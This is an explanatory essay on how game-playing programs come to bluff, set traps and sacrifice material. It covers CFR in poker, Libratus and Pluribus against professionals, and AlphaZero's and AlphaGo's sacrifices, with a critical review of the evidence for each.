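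The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy. The bettor in the first example could announce that it bluffs with half its worthless hands and still average 75, as long as it kept its cards hidden. Perolat and colleagues point out that chess, where nothing is hidden, does not require such randomness.

Researchers measure a strategy's distance from equilibrium by its *exploitability*. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) defines this as how much worse the strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its most damaging opponent. Low exploitability means a strategy is safe, but not that it wins as much as possible from weak players. One of the fixed opponents in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of learning to exploit poor play, never bets or calls in Kuhn's game. Against this opponent, a first player who bets every hand wins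 one unit each time, while one who plays the equilibrium strategy with γ = 1 wins only 2/9 of a unit on average.

With three or more players, the guarantee fails even if the game is zero-sum. One player's mistake may cost a second player money and benefit only the third. In a three-player version of Kuhn's poker with four cards, the second player can shift winnings between the other two without leaving equilibrium or changing its own average winnings. Players who each work out an equilibrium separately may also find different ones, and their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. The theory therefore supports Libratus, which plays against one opponent, more firmly than Pluribus, which plays against five.

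### How an algorithm arrives at bluffing

Solving equations by hand works only for tiny games. Larger games need an algorithm, and the one most widely used in poker is based on *regret*. *CFR-p* (2023) defines the regret for an action as the payoff it would have brought minus the payoff of the action chosen, with the other players' choices held fixed.

*Regret matching*, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, adds up these regrets over repeated play. In the next round it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring actions whose total is negative. If no total is positive, it gives all actions equal probability.

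*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) applies this rule to games with several decisions. It keeps a separate set of totals for each *information set*, a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart because the opponent's cards are hidden. *OpenHoldem* (2020) sets out the loop. On each iteration t, the algorithm goes through the game tree with the current strategies and computes a counterfactual value for every action a at every information set I:

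vᵗ(I, a) = Σₕ π₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h, a).

Here h runs over the situations in I, and uᵢ(h, a) is player i's expected payoff if it takes action a in situation h and both players then follow their current strategies. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to h, assuming that player i always chooses the actions that lead there. Leaving out player i's own probabilities lets the algorithm learn about decisions that its current strategy rarely reaches, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

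The algorithm then subtracts the average value under the current strategy, vᵗ(I), to obtain the regret for each action, and adds it to the running total:

Rᵀ(I, a) = Σₜ [vᵗ(I, a) − vᵗ(I)].

Regret matching turns the totals into the next strategy. After many iterations, the algorithm outputs each player's average strategy over the whole run.

The first example shows how this leads to bluffing. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the bettor always bets its strong hand, and we start with a bettor that never bluffs and an opponent that calls half the time. CFR normally starts from equal probabilities, which are the equilibrium here. The table shows the totals after each iteration.

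| Iteration | Chance of bluffing | Chance of calling | Total for bluffing | Total for checking | Total for calling | Total for folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −25 | +25 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | +25 | −25 | −25 | +25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +25 | −75 | +25 | +25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | +25 | −75 | +50 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | +25 | −25 | +50 | −50 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | +25 | +25 | +50 | −100 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | +50 | +50 | −100 |
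| 8 | 0 | 1 | −50 | +50 | +50 | −50 |

On iteration 1, every bet comes from a strong hand, so calling loses money and the opponent switches to folding. That makes bluffing profitable, and by iteration 3 the bettor bluffs with every worthless hand. Calling then becomes profitable, so the opponent returns to it, and by iteration 8 the bettor has stopped bluffing. The strategies keep cycling, but their averages approach one half for both bluffing and calling. The calculation uses only the payoffs and the probabilities of reaching each decision, without any reference to deception or the opponent's beliefs.

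The average strategies converge because each player's regret per iteration shrinks towards zero. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) notes that a player's total regret cannot exceed the sum of its regrets at the separate information sets. Regret matching keeps each of these from growing faster than the square root of the number of iterations. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player could have gained more than ε per iteration by switching to some fixed strategy, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

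In small games, CFR gets close to an equilibrium quickly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an exploitability of 0.0082 in Kuhn's poker after 100 iterations of CFR, compared with 0.4583 for random play. A faster variant, CFR+, produced Cepheus, a program that plays very near an equilibrium in two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes. A perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from Cepheus.

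Ordinary tree search does worse at this task. The same 2026 paper tested a form of Monte Carlo tree search that guesses the hidden cards and then searches as if they were visible. With more simulations, it increasingly chose a single action, which a well-prepared opponent can exploit. In *BluffJAX* (2026), two standard reinforcement learning algorithms beat random play in Kuhn's poker by a fair margin, but their strategies tended to oscillate, much like those in the table before averaging. DeepNash's training method changes the rewards to damp such oscillations.

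Algorithms can learn to bluff without aiming for an equilibrium. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two agents against each other for 100,000 games of a small two-round poker game. One agent used CFR, and the other was a deep Q-network, which learns to predict the return from each action. Neither was instructed to bluff. In 100,000 further games, both often raised with weak hands, and the opponent folded to 36% of the CFR agent's bluffs and 34% of the network's.

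Those counts depend on a generous definition. The simpler of the two bluff detectors counted any raise with an unpaired card below a ten as a bluff, even though a 9 beats more than half of the opponent's possible cards before the shared card appears. The CFR agent's counted bluffs were most frequent with cards from 7 to 9. A stricter, statistical detector found fewer bluffs but similar success rates (37% and 39%). Začiragić and colleagues acknowledge that training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play, and their CFR agent treated the network as a fixed opponent on each update instead of solving for both sides. Their experiment supports the claim that bluffing can arise from pursuing winnings alone, but it does not test whether the agents bluffed at the optimal rate.

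## Chess and Go games in which the program gave up material or territory

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, unlike poker players, so giving up a pawn or some territory can help only if the resulting position is better or the opponent misjudges it. A win alone does not show which was the case. The difference matters for AlphaZero because its best-known sacrifices come from matches against a single opponent, Stockfish.

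### How search can favour a sacrifice before it pays

Sadler and Regan (2019), in *Game Changer*, print part of a search from AlphaZero's 2018 match with Stockfish. AlphaZero, playing White, had given up two pawns in the opening and was choosing its 30th move. The other pieces balanced on the usual scale, so White was two points behind. Yet after examining only 64 positions, AlphaZero put its expected score at 65.7%, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. On the scale from −1 to +1, that is a value of about 0.31. These were the four moves with the highest policy probability:

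| Move | Policy probability | Share of the search | Expected score after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.Bd3 | 29.8% | 19.4% | 60.1% |
| 30.Bf3 | 18.8% | 13.4% | 64.5% |
| 30.c6 | 16.2% | 10.4% | 77.3% |
| 30.d5 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 87.1% |

Such a short search stops long before the end of the game, so these scores rest on value estimates that the network learned from 44 million games of self-play. If White usually won training games in which its bishops had open diagonals towards the enemy king, the network can give such a position a high value even with two pawns missing. A sacrifice can therefore score well once the search reaches the kind of position that won in training, however many moves those wins took. The figures above are for a position where the pawns were already gone, but the search works the same way when AlphaZero decides whether to give them up.

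Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero faced, rated positions using handcrafted features. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, told Sadler and Regan that such engines apply a feature like mobility (how freely the pieces can move) with little regard for the rest of the position. Mobility must therefore have a low weight, or it would distort the ratings of the many positions in which it hardly matters. A neural network can learn to weight mobility heavily in some positions and lightly in others, so it can rate mobility as enough compensation for a pawn in positions where an engine with a low, fixed weight would not.

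Sadler and Regan suggest that the search contributes too. Stockfish rates a position by the best line it has found for both sides, whereas AlphaZero averages the estimates from all its simulations, which gives more weight to the moves it has searched most. A position with many promising continuations can therefore score well before the search has found a concrete way to profit from it. But averaging can also mask a single strong reply to a sacrifice until the search has visited that reply often enough.

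### Two long pawn sacrifices

AlphaZero played Black in another 2018 game, which Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class". After White's 31st move, each side had two rooks, two minor pieces (bishops or knights) and six pawns. Black's most advanced pawn was on a3, two squares from promotion, but a white pawn blocked it. Sadler, a grandmaster, considered the a3 pawn one of Black's strongest assets.

AlphaZero, playing Black, drove White's knight to c2 with 31...c5. The knight now attacked Black's a-pawn, but AlphaZero did not defend it and over the next three moves advanced its g-pawn to g3. The g-pawn confined White's king to the corner and hemmed in White's bishop, and the loss of the a-pawn opened a file for Black's rooks.

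| Move | Event | Pawns, Black minus White |
|---|---|---|
| 33.Nxa3 | White takes the a-pawn | −1 |
| 40...bxc4 | Black wins a pawn back | 0 |
| 42.Nxc3 | White takes another pawn | −1 |
| 50...Rxa2 | Black wins a pawn back again | 0 |
| 57...Bc5 | Stockfish loses | 0 |

AlphaZero, playing Black, was a pawn behind for most of moves 33 to 50. It evened the material on move 40, then advanced another pawn to where White could take it. At the end material was equal, but White could not stop AlphaZero's last queenside pawn from promoting.

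Nielsen (2019), in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, describes a longer wait to recover sacrificed material. Playing White, AlphaZero let Stockfish take a pawn on move 6, did not regain material equality until move 37, and won on move 57. Nielsen, who headed world champion Magnus Carlsen's team of analysts, was struck by how calmly AlphaZero improved its position in the meantime, as if it had no need to justify the sacrifice. Its training had given it no reason to hurry. Grandmasters already knew the sacrifice as the Anti-Moscow Gambit, which was in fashion at the 2007 world championship.

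In a 2018 game discussed in Sadler's *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, AlphaZero played the quiet move 15.a4, which none of Sadler's other engines rated highly. Against the natural reply 15...a6, AlphaZero's main line included giving up a knight for a pawn on move 19, and it put its expected score there at 88.7%. Stockfish chose a different reply, so the sacrifice was never played, and AlphaZero won.

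*AlphaZero vs the Drawn Evaluation*, a blog post by novacek, reports that Stockfish evaluated one game that AlphaZero won at +0.2 pawns on move 38, which is practically level. Five moves later, Stockfish's position was lost. In another game that AlphaZero won, a later version, Stockfish 10, at first rated AlphaZero slightly behind, but after more time rated it a full pawn ahead. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how long Stockfish searched, and not only from how it values pieces.

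### A queen sacrifice and four grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that human players might not know. They searched the network's internal activations for directions that correspond to plans lasting several moves. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

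One of the resulting puzzles includes a queen sacrifice. AlphaZero's choice for White is 9.Bg5, which attacks a knight and provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, where it could have gone at once. One line of the search continues 9...h6 10.Be3 0-0 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. Black's knight move uncovers an attack on White's queen, and White gives up the queen with 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4. In return for the queen, worth 9 points, White gets a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7 in total.

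White has no forced win afterwards and continues to develop pieces, but Schut and colleagues judge White to be better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If White plays 9.Be3 immediately and the same exchanges follow with that pawn still on h7, White is lost. Whether the queen is worth giving up therefore depends on moving a pawn one square, which a fixed scale of piece values cannot express. This line comes from AlphaZero's search, however, and the queens stay on the board in the continuation the search rated best for both sides, so the example is evidence of how AlphaZero evaluates positions more than of how it plays.

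Schut and colleagues then tested whether grandmasters could learn such ideas. Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Their percentages work out to a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The test had few puzzles and no comparison group, so some of the gain could be due to easier puzzles in the second set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

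The results for individual ideas are more informative about sacrifices. The grandmaster who studied the idea behind 9.Bg5 solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. The lesson on another idea, playing for space while behind in material, did not succeed. Before that lesson, a grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in a position where White was a pawn down. In a new position after the lesson, AlphaZero advanced an edge pawn and left Black's extra pawn alone. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black could then defend the extra pawn with a rook. AlphaZero's line allowed that defence on the assumption that the rook would be badly placed.

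Carlsen learned from AlphaZero more informally. Nielsen reports that in 2019 Carlsen said he had become a very different player, and credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov. That year Carlsen sacrificed a pawn against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov and pushed his h-pawn up to Black's king, as AlphaZero often did. Nielsen considered Mamedyarov strategically lost despite the extra pawn, but Mamedyarov drew the game.

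### Piece values came first in training

These moves are all sacrifices on the human scale of piece values. AlphaZero appears to have learned that scale during training, although novacek suggests that it gives up pawns because it never did. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to use human concepts to predict the value estimates of networks from successive stages of training. Material was the main predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

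Kramnik, a co-author of that study, compared AlphaZero's style of play at successive stages and likewise found that a grasp of material value came before long-term sacrifices. His comparison is one expert's judgement, and the statistical result is a correlation, which cannot establish that the network uses these concepts when it evaluates a position. Still, both fit the near-human piece values that Kramnik and some of the same colleagues had earlier derived from AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero seems to have learned first what pieces are usually worth and later when something else matters more.

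### Territory and margin in Go

In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and whoever has more territory at the end wins. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Human players seldom did this so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent secure a wide strip of territory along that edge. In return, AlphaGo gained influence over the centre, which might become territory later.

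According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves gave this move a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo must therefore have found it mainly through search and its value estimate, even though it had learned partly from human games. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. Silver and colleagues recall Lee saying afterwards that it convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

AlphaGo won the game, but this move is harder to call a sacrifice than the loss of a pawn in chess. Go has no agreed equivalent of the standard point values for chess pieces, so what AlphaGo gave up depends on how one values territory that neither side yet holds securely.

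AlphaGo also tended to give up points when it was ahead. Its training rewarded a win with +1 and a loss with −1, whatever the score. If it could win with a probability of 90% by keeping a ten-point lead, or 97% by conceding eight points to settle a dangerous fight, conceding would be better, with an expected result of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 rather than 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but the score is weak evidence of a close game because the program wasn't trained to win by more.

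In this case AlphaGo gives up points for safety and may never get them back, whereas a positional sacrifice in chess is meant to bring a later advantage. Some concessions may not even make the win safer. If two moves each have about a 99.9% chance of winning, the difference between them can be smaller than the error in the network's estimates. AlphaGo then has no reliable basis for choosing the move that keeps more points, and observers may mistake an arbitrary choice for a subtle plan.

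### Selected games and a disputed opponent

The chess games that made AlphaZero's style famous are a small selection of those it played. In the main 2018 match it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, counts 110 published games from that match and 100 from another with prescribed openings. Sadler picked ten favourites from each group. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* quotes DeepMind's researchers as claiming only that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage "in several games". The published games show that it can play this way, but not how often it does or how often such sacrifices fail to win.

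AlphaZero could also be extremely solid. By the end of training, the opening it played most against itself was the Berlin Defence, which has a reputation for leading to draws. Nielsen concludes that AlphaZero chooses whatever works best, whether that means giving up material or defending patiently.

Critics also questioned the strength of AlphaZero's opponent, Stockfish. In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and lost none. Stockfish had little memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for every move, so it could not spend longer on difficult decisions. ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) explains that for the 2018 match, DeepMind gave Stockfish 44 processor cores, far more memory and three hours per game, plus 15 seconds for each move. McGourty adds that AlphaZero also beat the newer Stockfish 9, and that it still won with a tenth of its opponent's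 time and lost only when it had a thirtieth.

These results largely answer the complaint about settings, but they cannot show that each sacrifice was sound, because Stockfish may have repeatedly misjudged the same kind of position. Testing soundness requires other opponents, and one of AlphaZero's sacrifices has been played against them. In a line of the Grünfeld Defence, AlphaZero offered a pawn with 10...f4. DeepMind had set up the position before that move, and Nielsen says AlphaZero rated the position poorly but considered the sacrifice relatively the best option for Black. AlphaZero drew with it against Stockfish 8. When two other engines tried it in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Stockfish drew and AllieStein, which uses a neural network, lost. Three games are very few, but they fit AlphaZero's assessment that the sacrifice was the best option in a poor position.

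### Leela and Stockfish since 2018

Leela Chess Zero, trained in the style of AlphaZero, also offers material for an attack. *Second Bravest Rook in Chess History!* (agadmator's Chess Channel, 2026) recounts a game from the final of TCEC's 18th season in which Leela repeatedly offered Stockfish a rook. The organisers had prescribed the moves up to move 16, so Leela did not choose the sharp opening. Stockfish won the match 53.5–46.5.

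Stockfish has since replaced its handcrafted evaluation with a neural network, and it now plays long-term sacrifices against Leela. Sadler (2025), in *Whole-board play!*, analyses a game from the final of TCEC's 28th season in which Stockfish, playing White, let Leela take a rook for a bishop on move 15, a loss of two points on the usual scale. Stockfish still estimated its advantage at 1.54 pawns. Its estimate fell to 0.67 on move 19, then rose to 2.23 on move 24 and 3.40 on move 26. Stockfish regained the lost material by move 30 and won.

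Leela evaluated its own position as worse throughout the game, so both engines' evaluations favored Stockfish, the side with less material. In AlphaZero's games, the engines' evaluations often disagreed when one side sacrificed material. The agreement in the 2025 game makes it less likely that Stockfish's sacrifice worked only because Leela misjudged it.

Engines without neural networks can also play this way. Sadler recalled a 2020 game in which Stockfish, still using its handcrafted evaluation, gave up a rook for a bishop against the engine rofChade and then attacked the weakened king. In his account of TCEC's 16th season, he also mentions a bishop sacrifice by Stockfish that left AllieStein with an extra piece it could hardly use. Stockfish rates a position by its best line rather than by averaging as AlphaZero does, so averaging isn't necessary either. A learned evaluation may make lasting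 sacrifices easier to find, but an engine can also find some of them with deep search and well-tuned features.

Not all sacrifices by engines deserve trust. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler says he would not bet on the soundness of those by the engine StoofVlees. A bold style also does not guarantee strength. According to Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a post on a computer chess forum, Leela lost the finals of seasons 23 to 28, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100.

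Stockfish's opponent in the 2026 final was Reckless, which Chessdom describes as very aggressive. Stockfish won 59–41. Willingness to give up material set AlphaZero apart from Stockfish in 2018, but it no longer separates the two kinds of engine so clearly. Commentators again selected the later games, so we can't tell from them whether Leela still sacrifices more often than Stockfish.

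## What the poker matches of Libratus and Pluribus show

Most of what people know about AlphaZero's sacrifices comes from selected games. For Libratus and Pluribus, the researchers reported results over every hand of the matches against professionals, so the win rates do not depend on which hands someone chose to highlight. It is much less clear how often the programs set traps or otherwise delayed a payoff, because most accounts of such play come from players and developers, who give few counts.

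Both programs play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player receives two private cards. The first round of betting takes place before any shared cards appear, the second after three shared cards, the third after a fourth, and the last after a fifth.

### How Libratus chooses an action

The two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for an algorithm to visit each one even once. Libratus therefore starts from a *blueprint*, a strategy for the whole hand that counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) computes in advance for a simplified game. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), the simplified game includes only some bet sizes and treats similar cards as identical. In the last round, it sorts 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups.

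Libratus usually follows the blueprint for the first two rounds, where the blueprint does not group cards. When the third round begins, it computes a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. It repeats the calculation after every later bet by the opponent, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that starting in the first half of the hand would have taken too much computation, because the calculation always ran to the end of the hand.

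A more detailed strategy for the end of a hand can make the program easier to beat, because an opponent can change which hands they play to that point. To guard against this, Libratus gives the opponent a choice in its calculation. For example, if an opponent with two kings would win 300 chips on average against the blueprint from the third round on, they can either take 300 chips or play on against the new strategy. The opponent has the same kind of choice with every other hand, and Libratus looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better than taking the chips.

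In one small version of hold'em, solving with the safeguard reduced exploitability from 41 to 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while solving without it raised exploitability to 397. In another small version, solving without the safeguard worked better. Libratus solved without the safeguard once in each hand, when it reached the third round, and with it afterwards, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover all of its play.

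### How Pluribus searches part of a hand

With six players, computing to the end of the hand takes too long. Pluribus follows its blueprint in the first round unless an opponent bets an unusual amount. From then on, it searches only a limited way ahead, so it needs values for the situations where the search stops.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why giving each choice a single fixed value is not enough. Suppose a program searches one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will choose rock, paper and scissors equally often. Every choice then has a value of 0, so the program could always play rock, but a real opponent would notice and always play paper.

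Pluribus avoids this by letting each player in the search choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The search estimates the result by playing out the hand with the strategies the players choose. If Pluribus plays in an unbalanced way, an opponent in the search can switch to the strategy that exploits it. The estimates also let winnings in the last betting round affect a decision in the second, even though the search stops before the last round.

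Pluribus also has to avoid giving away its cards, so it tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand. It then computes what it would do with every one of those hands before acting on the hand it holds.

### Results against professionals

Libratus played four specialists in the two-player game over 20 days in January 2017. Pluribus played in two formats, one with five professionals and one copy of the program, and the other with one professional and five copies. The win rates below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

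| Match | Professionals | Hands | Program's win rate | Standard error | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, two players | 4 | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 | 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus, five humans | 13, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one human | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson | 5,000 each | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one human | Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | not given |

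The standard error for Libratus is inferred from its p value, assuming that the hands were independent. That assumption is only approximate because both sides changed their play during the match, but the margin is large. TribLive's *CMU team publishes paper on how their poker-playing AI beat the best* reports that the humans never led and that even the most successful, Dong Kim, lost about 86,000 chips.

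The results for Pluribus are less decisive. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether it was profitable, using a one-tailed test. A conventional 95% interval for the match against five humans runs from about −1 to 97, which just includes zero. After the paper was finished, Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* (2019) added a result against Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker. That result is compatible with no advantage. Since equilibrium theory gives no guarantee with six players, these matches are the main evidence for Pluribus's strength.

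### The dispute over luck

In *Playing the Player*, a white paper about their own poker program, Paterson and Sanders (2025) call Pluribus's result contentious. They point out that Pluribus lost chips overall in the published hands and came out ahead only when the results were adjusted with a statistical correction called AIVAT.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues developed the correction in *AIVAT* (2018) because matches against people often last only a few days, which may be too short for luck to average out. AIVAT estimates how much the program's luck was worth and subtracts that from its winnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program is equally likely to get good or bad cards, and that it wins 350 chips with good cards and loses 200 with bad ones. Its true average is 75 chips per hand, but if it gets good cards in three hands out of four, its raw average is 212.5.

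Suppose the correction uses values of +300 for good cards and −300 for bad cards. Subtracting these values turns the results into +50 and +100, and the lucky sample averages 62.5, much closer to the true average of 75. Less accurate values of +100 and −100 would give results of +250 and −100, and the lucky sample would average 162.5. Over many hands the average would still be 75, so a poor estimate removes less of the luck but doesn't favour the program.

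Facebook AI explains that AIVAT's correction keeps the result unbiased, so a losing program would still show a loss over enough hands. This conflicts with Paterson and Sanders's description of AIVAT as a score for how closely Pluribus followed an ideal strategy, because a program could do well on such a score while losing steadily.

Facebook AI addressed the same objection six years before the white paper. It explained that top professionals commonly lose chips over a stretch of 10,000 hands because of bad luck, and that AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. By that figure, the standard error without AIVAT would be about 79 instead of 25, and a program with a true win rate of 48 would lose chips in roughly 27% of matches of this length. Results also varied widely in Paterson and Sanders's own trial. Their program's win rate differed by as much as 180 thousandths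 of a big blind per hand between stretches of 10,000 hands, and they conclude that 10,000 hands are too few for a reliable result.

The raw loss is therefore weak evidence against Pluribus, but the conclusion that Pluribus won that match depends on AIVAT. Libratus's win doesn't depend on AIVAT, because its raw chip total shows the same result. Its win rate of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand comes to about 17,600 big blinds over 120,000 hands, or $1.76 million in chips at the match's stakes, which agrees with the roughly $1.8 million it actually won.

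Paterson and Sanders also object that the professionals risked no money of their own and so had reason to gamble. The objection has some force for Libratus's match, where each player was guaranteed $20,000 and the worst performer got nothing more. In Pluribus's matches, the players did not know one another's scores, which Brown and Sandholm say removed the incentive to take extra risks.

### Traps and donk bets

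According to a video caption in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Pluribus "sets a trap" for professionals and wins. The caption doesn't give the cards or bets, so the following hand is invented. It uses the stakes of Pluribus's match and shows how such a trap can work.

The forced bets are 50 and 100 chips. An opponent raises to 300, and Pluribus, which has already put in the 100, calls with a pair of fives. The others fold, which leaves 650 in the pot. The first three shared cards are a king, a five and a two, so Pluribus now has three fives. It checks, the opponent bets 400, and Pluribus slow-plays the hand by only calling. The fourth shared card is a nine. Pluribus checks again, the opponent bets 1,000, and Pluribus raises to 3,500. Checking and then raising after an opponent bets is a *check-raise*.

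If the opponent is bluffing, raising on the second round would probably have ended the hand and won the 650 in the pot plus the bet of 400. Calling wins another 1,000 if the opponent bluffs again. But waiting may win less if the opponent has a king and would have called an early raise, and it gives the opponent another card that might beat three fives. The trap is worthwhile only if the gain against bluffs outweighs these disadvantages.

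Pluribus also has to play some weaker hands this way, or opponents could fold whenever it check-raises. So the same calculation that leads it to slow-play the fives may also lead it to call with a weak hand on the second round and raise as a bluff on the third.

A *donk bet* means calling on one round and then betting first on the next. It can make sense if the new cards help the caller's likely hands more than those of the opponent who raised earlier, who might otherwise check and see the next card for free. Many players consider it a mistake, since the raiser will often bet again, and checking gives the caller a chance to check-raise.

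Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus makes donk bets far more often than professionals do, but they give no figures. Brown says the observation came from the professionals' feedback, in an answer that gwern collected in the forum thread *Pluribus*. *Let's Read Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, raises the possibility that Pluribus found a use for donk bets that professionals would struggle to see. Its author looked for a discussion of actual hands to illustrate this but found none.

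Early in training, Pluribus sometimes *limped*, meaning that it stayed in the hand cheaply by calling the big blind in the first round instead of raising or folding. Self-play also led it to gradually stop doing this. Brown and Sandholm say this confirms the usual human advice against limping, which makes an exception for the player who has already put in half the big blind.

### Very large bets

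Libratus became known for *overbets*, bets larger than the pot. Sandholm and Brown (2017) say in *Science AMA Series* that people typically bet between half the pot and the full pot, while Libratus could bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot.

Ferguson and Ferguson's solution for the last round helps explain why such a bet can work. In the earlier example, the pot was 100, the bettor was equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and betting 100 earned the bettor 75 on average. With a bet of 2,000, about 49% of the bets should be bluffs, the opponent should call only about 5% of the time, and the bettor earns almost 98 on average. Even an opponent with a very good hand may face a nearly even chance of losing 2,000 chips by calling.

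*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Brown recalls that some professionals thought for five minutes with the second-best possible hand after Libratus had bet everything into a pot of $100 or $200. Such a bet would be far more than 20 times the pot, so he may not be remembering the amounts exactly. He also says that overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes poker.

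Like any other bluff or strong bet on the last round, an overbet there involves no long wait.

### Counts and impressions

Jason Les, who played against both programs, called Pluribus "an absolute monster bluffer" and said it bluffed more efficiently than most people. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which people find hard to do consistently. In gwern's thread, a reader reports that another professional in the matches thought the program had weaknesses. These opinions are informed, but none includes a figure for how often the program bluffed.

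| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Libratus beat professionals | Chips won over the whole match |
| Pluribus beat professionals | Chips won, after correction for luck |
| Pluribus makes more donk bets than professionals | Brown and Sandholm's statement, without a count |
| Overbets troubled the professionals | Brown's recollection |
| Pluribus bluffs more efficiently than most people | Les's opinion |
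| Pluribus set a trap | One captioned video |

Researchers could replace some of these impressions with counts. *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* (2025) includes all 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against five humans, taken from the supplement to Brown and Sandholm's paper. Anyone can search these hands for check-raises and donk bets.

Paterson and Sanders say that Libratus's hands were never made public. The published paper is consistent with this, since it lists no file of hands among its supplements and offers additional data only on request. However, the casino streamed the match online, and Brown recalls giving the professionals a log of Libratus's cards at the end of each day.

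Začiragić and colleagues did count bluffs, in the small two-round game Leduc hold'em. Their CFR agent attempted more bluffs than their deep Q-network. The network bluffed most with fours and fives, lower cards than the CFR agent favoured, according to the simpler of the two bluff detectors. The two agents' bluffs succeeded at similar rates, which the researchers take as a sign that bluffing is a feature of the game rather than the algorithm. But the agents trained against each other, and a bluff's success depends on how often the opponent folds, so the similarity may partly reflect their shared training.

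Both agents mostly called bluffs before the shared card appeared and mostly folded to them afterwards. Before the card appears, it can still improve the caller's hand. The study did not measure slow-plays, since its detectors looked only for raises with weak cards. Delay hardly reduced the weight of the network's rewards, since with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward four steps away kept 96% of its weight.

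### What carries over to the next hand

In these matches, a payoff could come at most three betting rounds after the first action of the hand. In the invented trap, the check-raise comes two decisions after the slow-play. Pluribus takes about 20 seconds to play a hand against copies of itself. Every player in its matches started each hand with 10,000 chips, so winning one hand did not increase a player's stack for the next.

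A human player may let opponents catch a small bluff in an early hand, hoping they will call a large bet in a later one. Neither program's training rewards this, because each hand is a separate episode. Pluribus's strategy stayed fixed during its matches, although a news report quoted by gwern says the researchers modified and retrained it beforehand, after Elias and others had found that it bluffed too often. In each hand, Libratus used only its own cards, the shared cards and that hand's betting. Sandholm and Brown say it never used opponents' cards, even after they were revealed.

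Slashdot's *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players* quotes Jimmy Chou, one of the four professionals who played Libratus, as saying that whenever they found a weakness, it disappeared the next day. Brown and Sandholm describe narrower changes. Each night, Libratus selected about three bet sizes that its opponents had used often in the first round and that its blueprint covered poorly. It computed replies to them and added those that were ready by morning. A weakness against one of those bet sizes could therefore disappear in a day, but the procedure did not search for other kinds of weakness.

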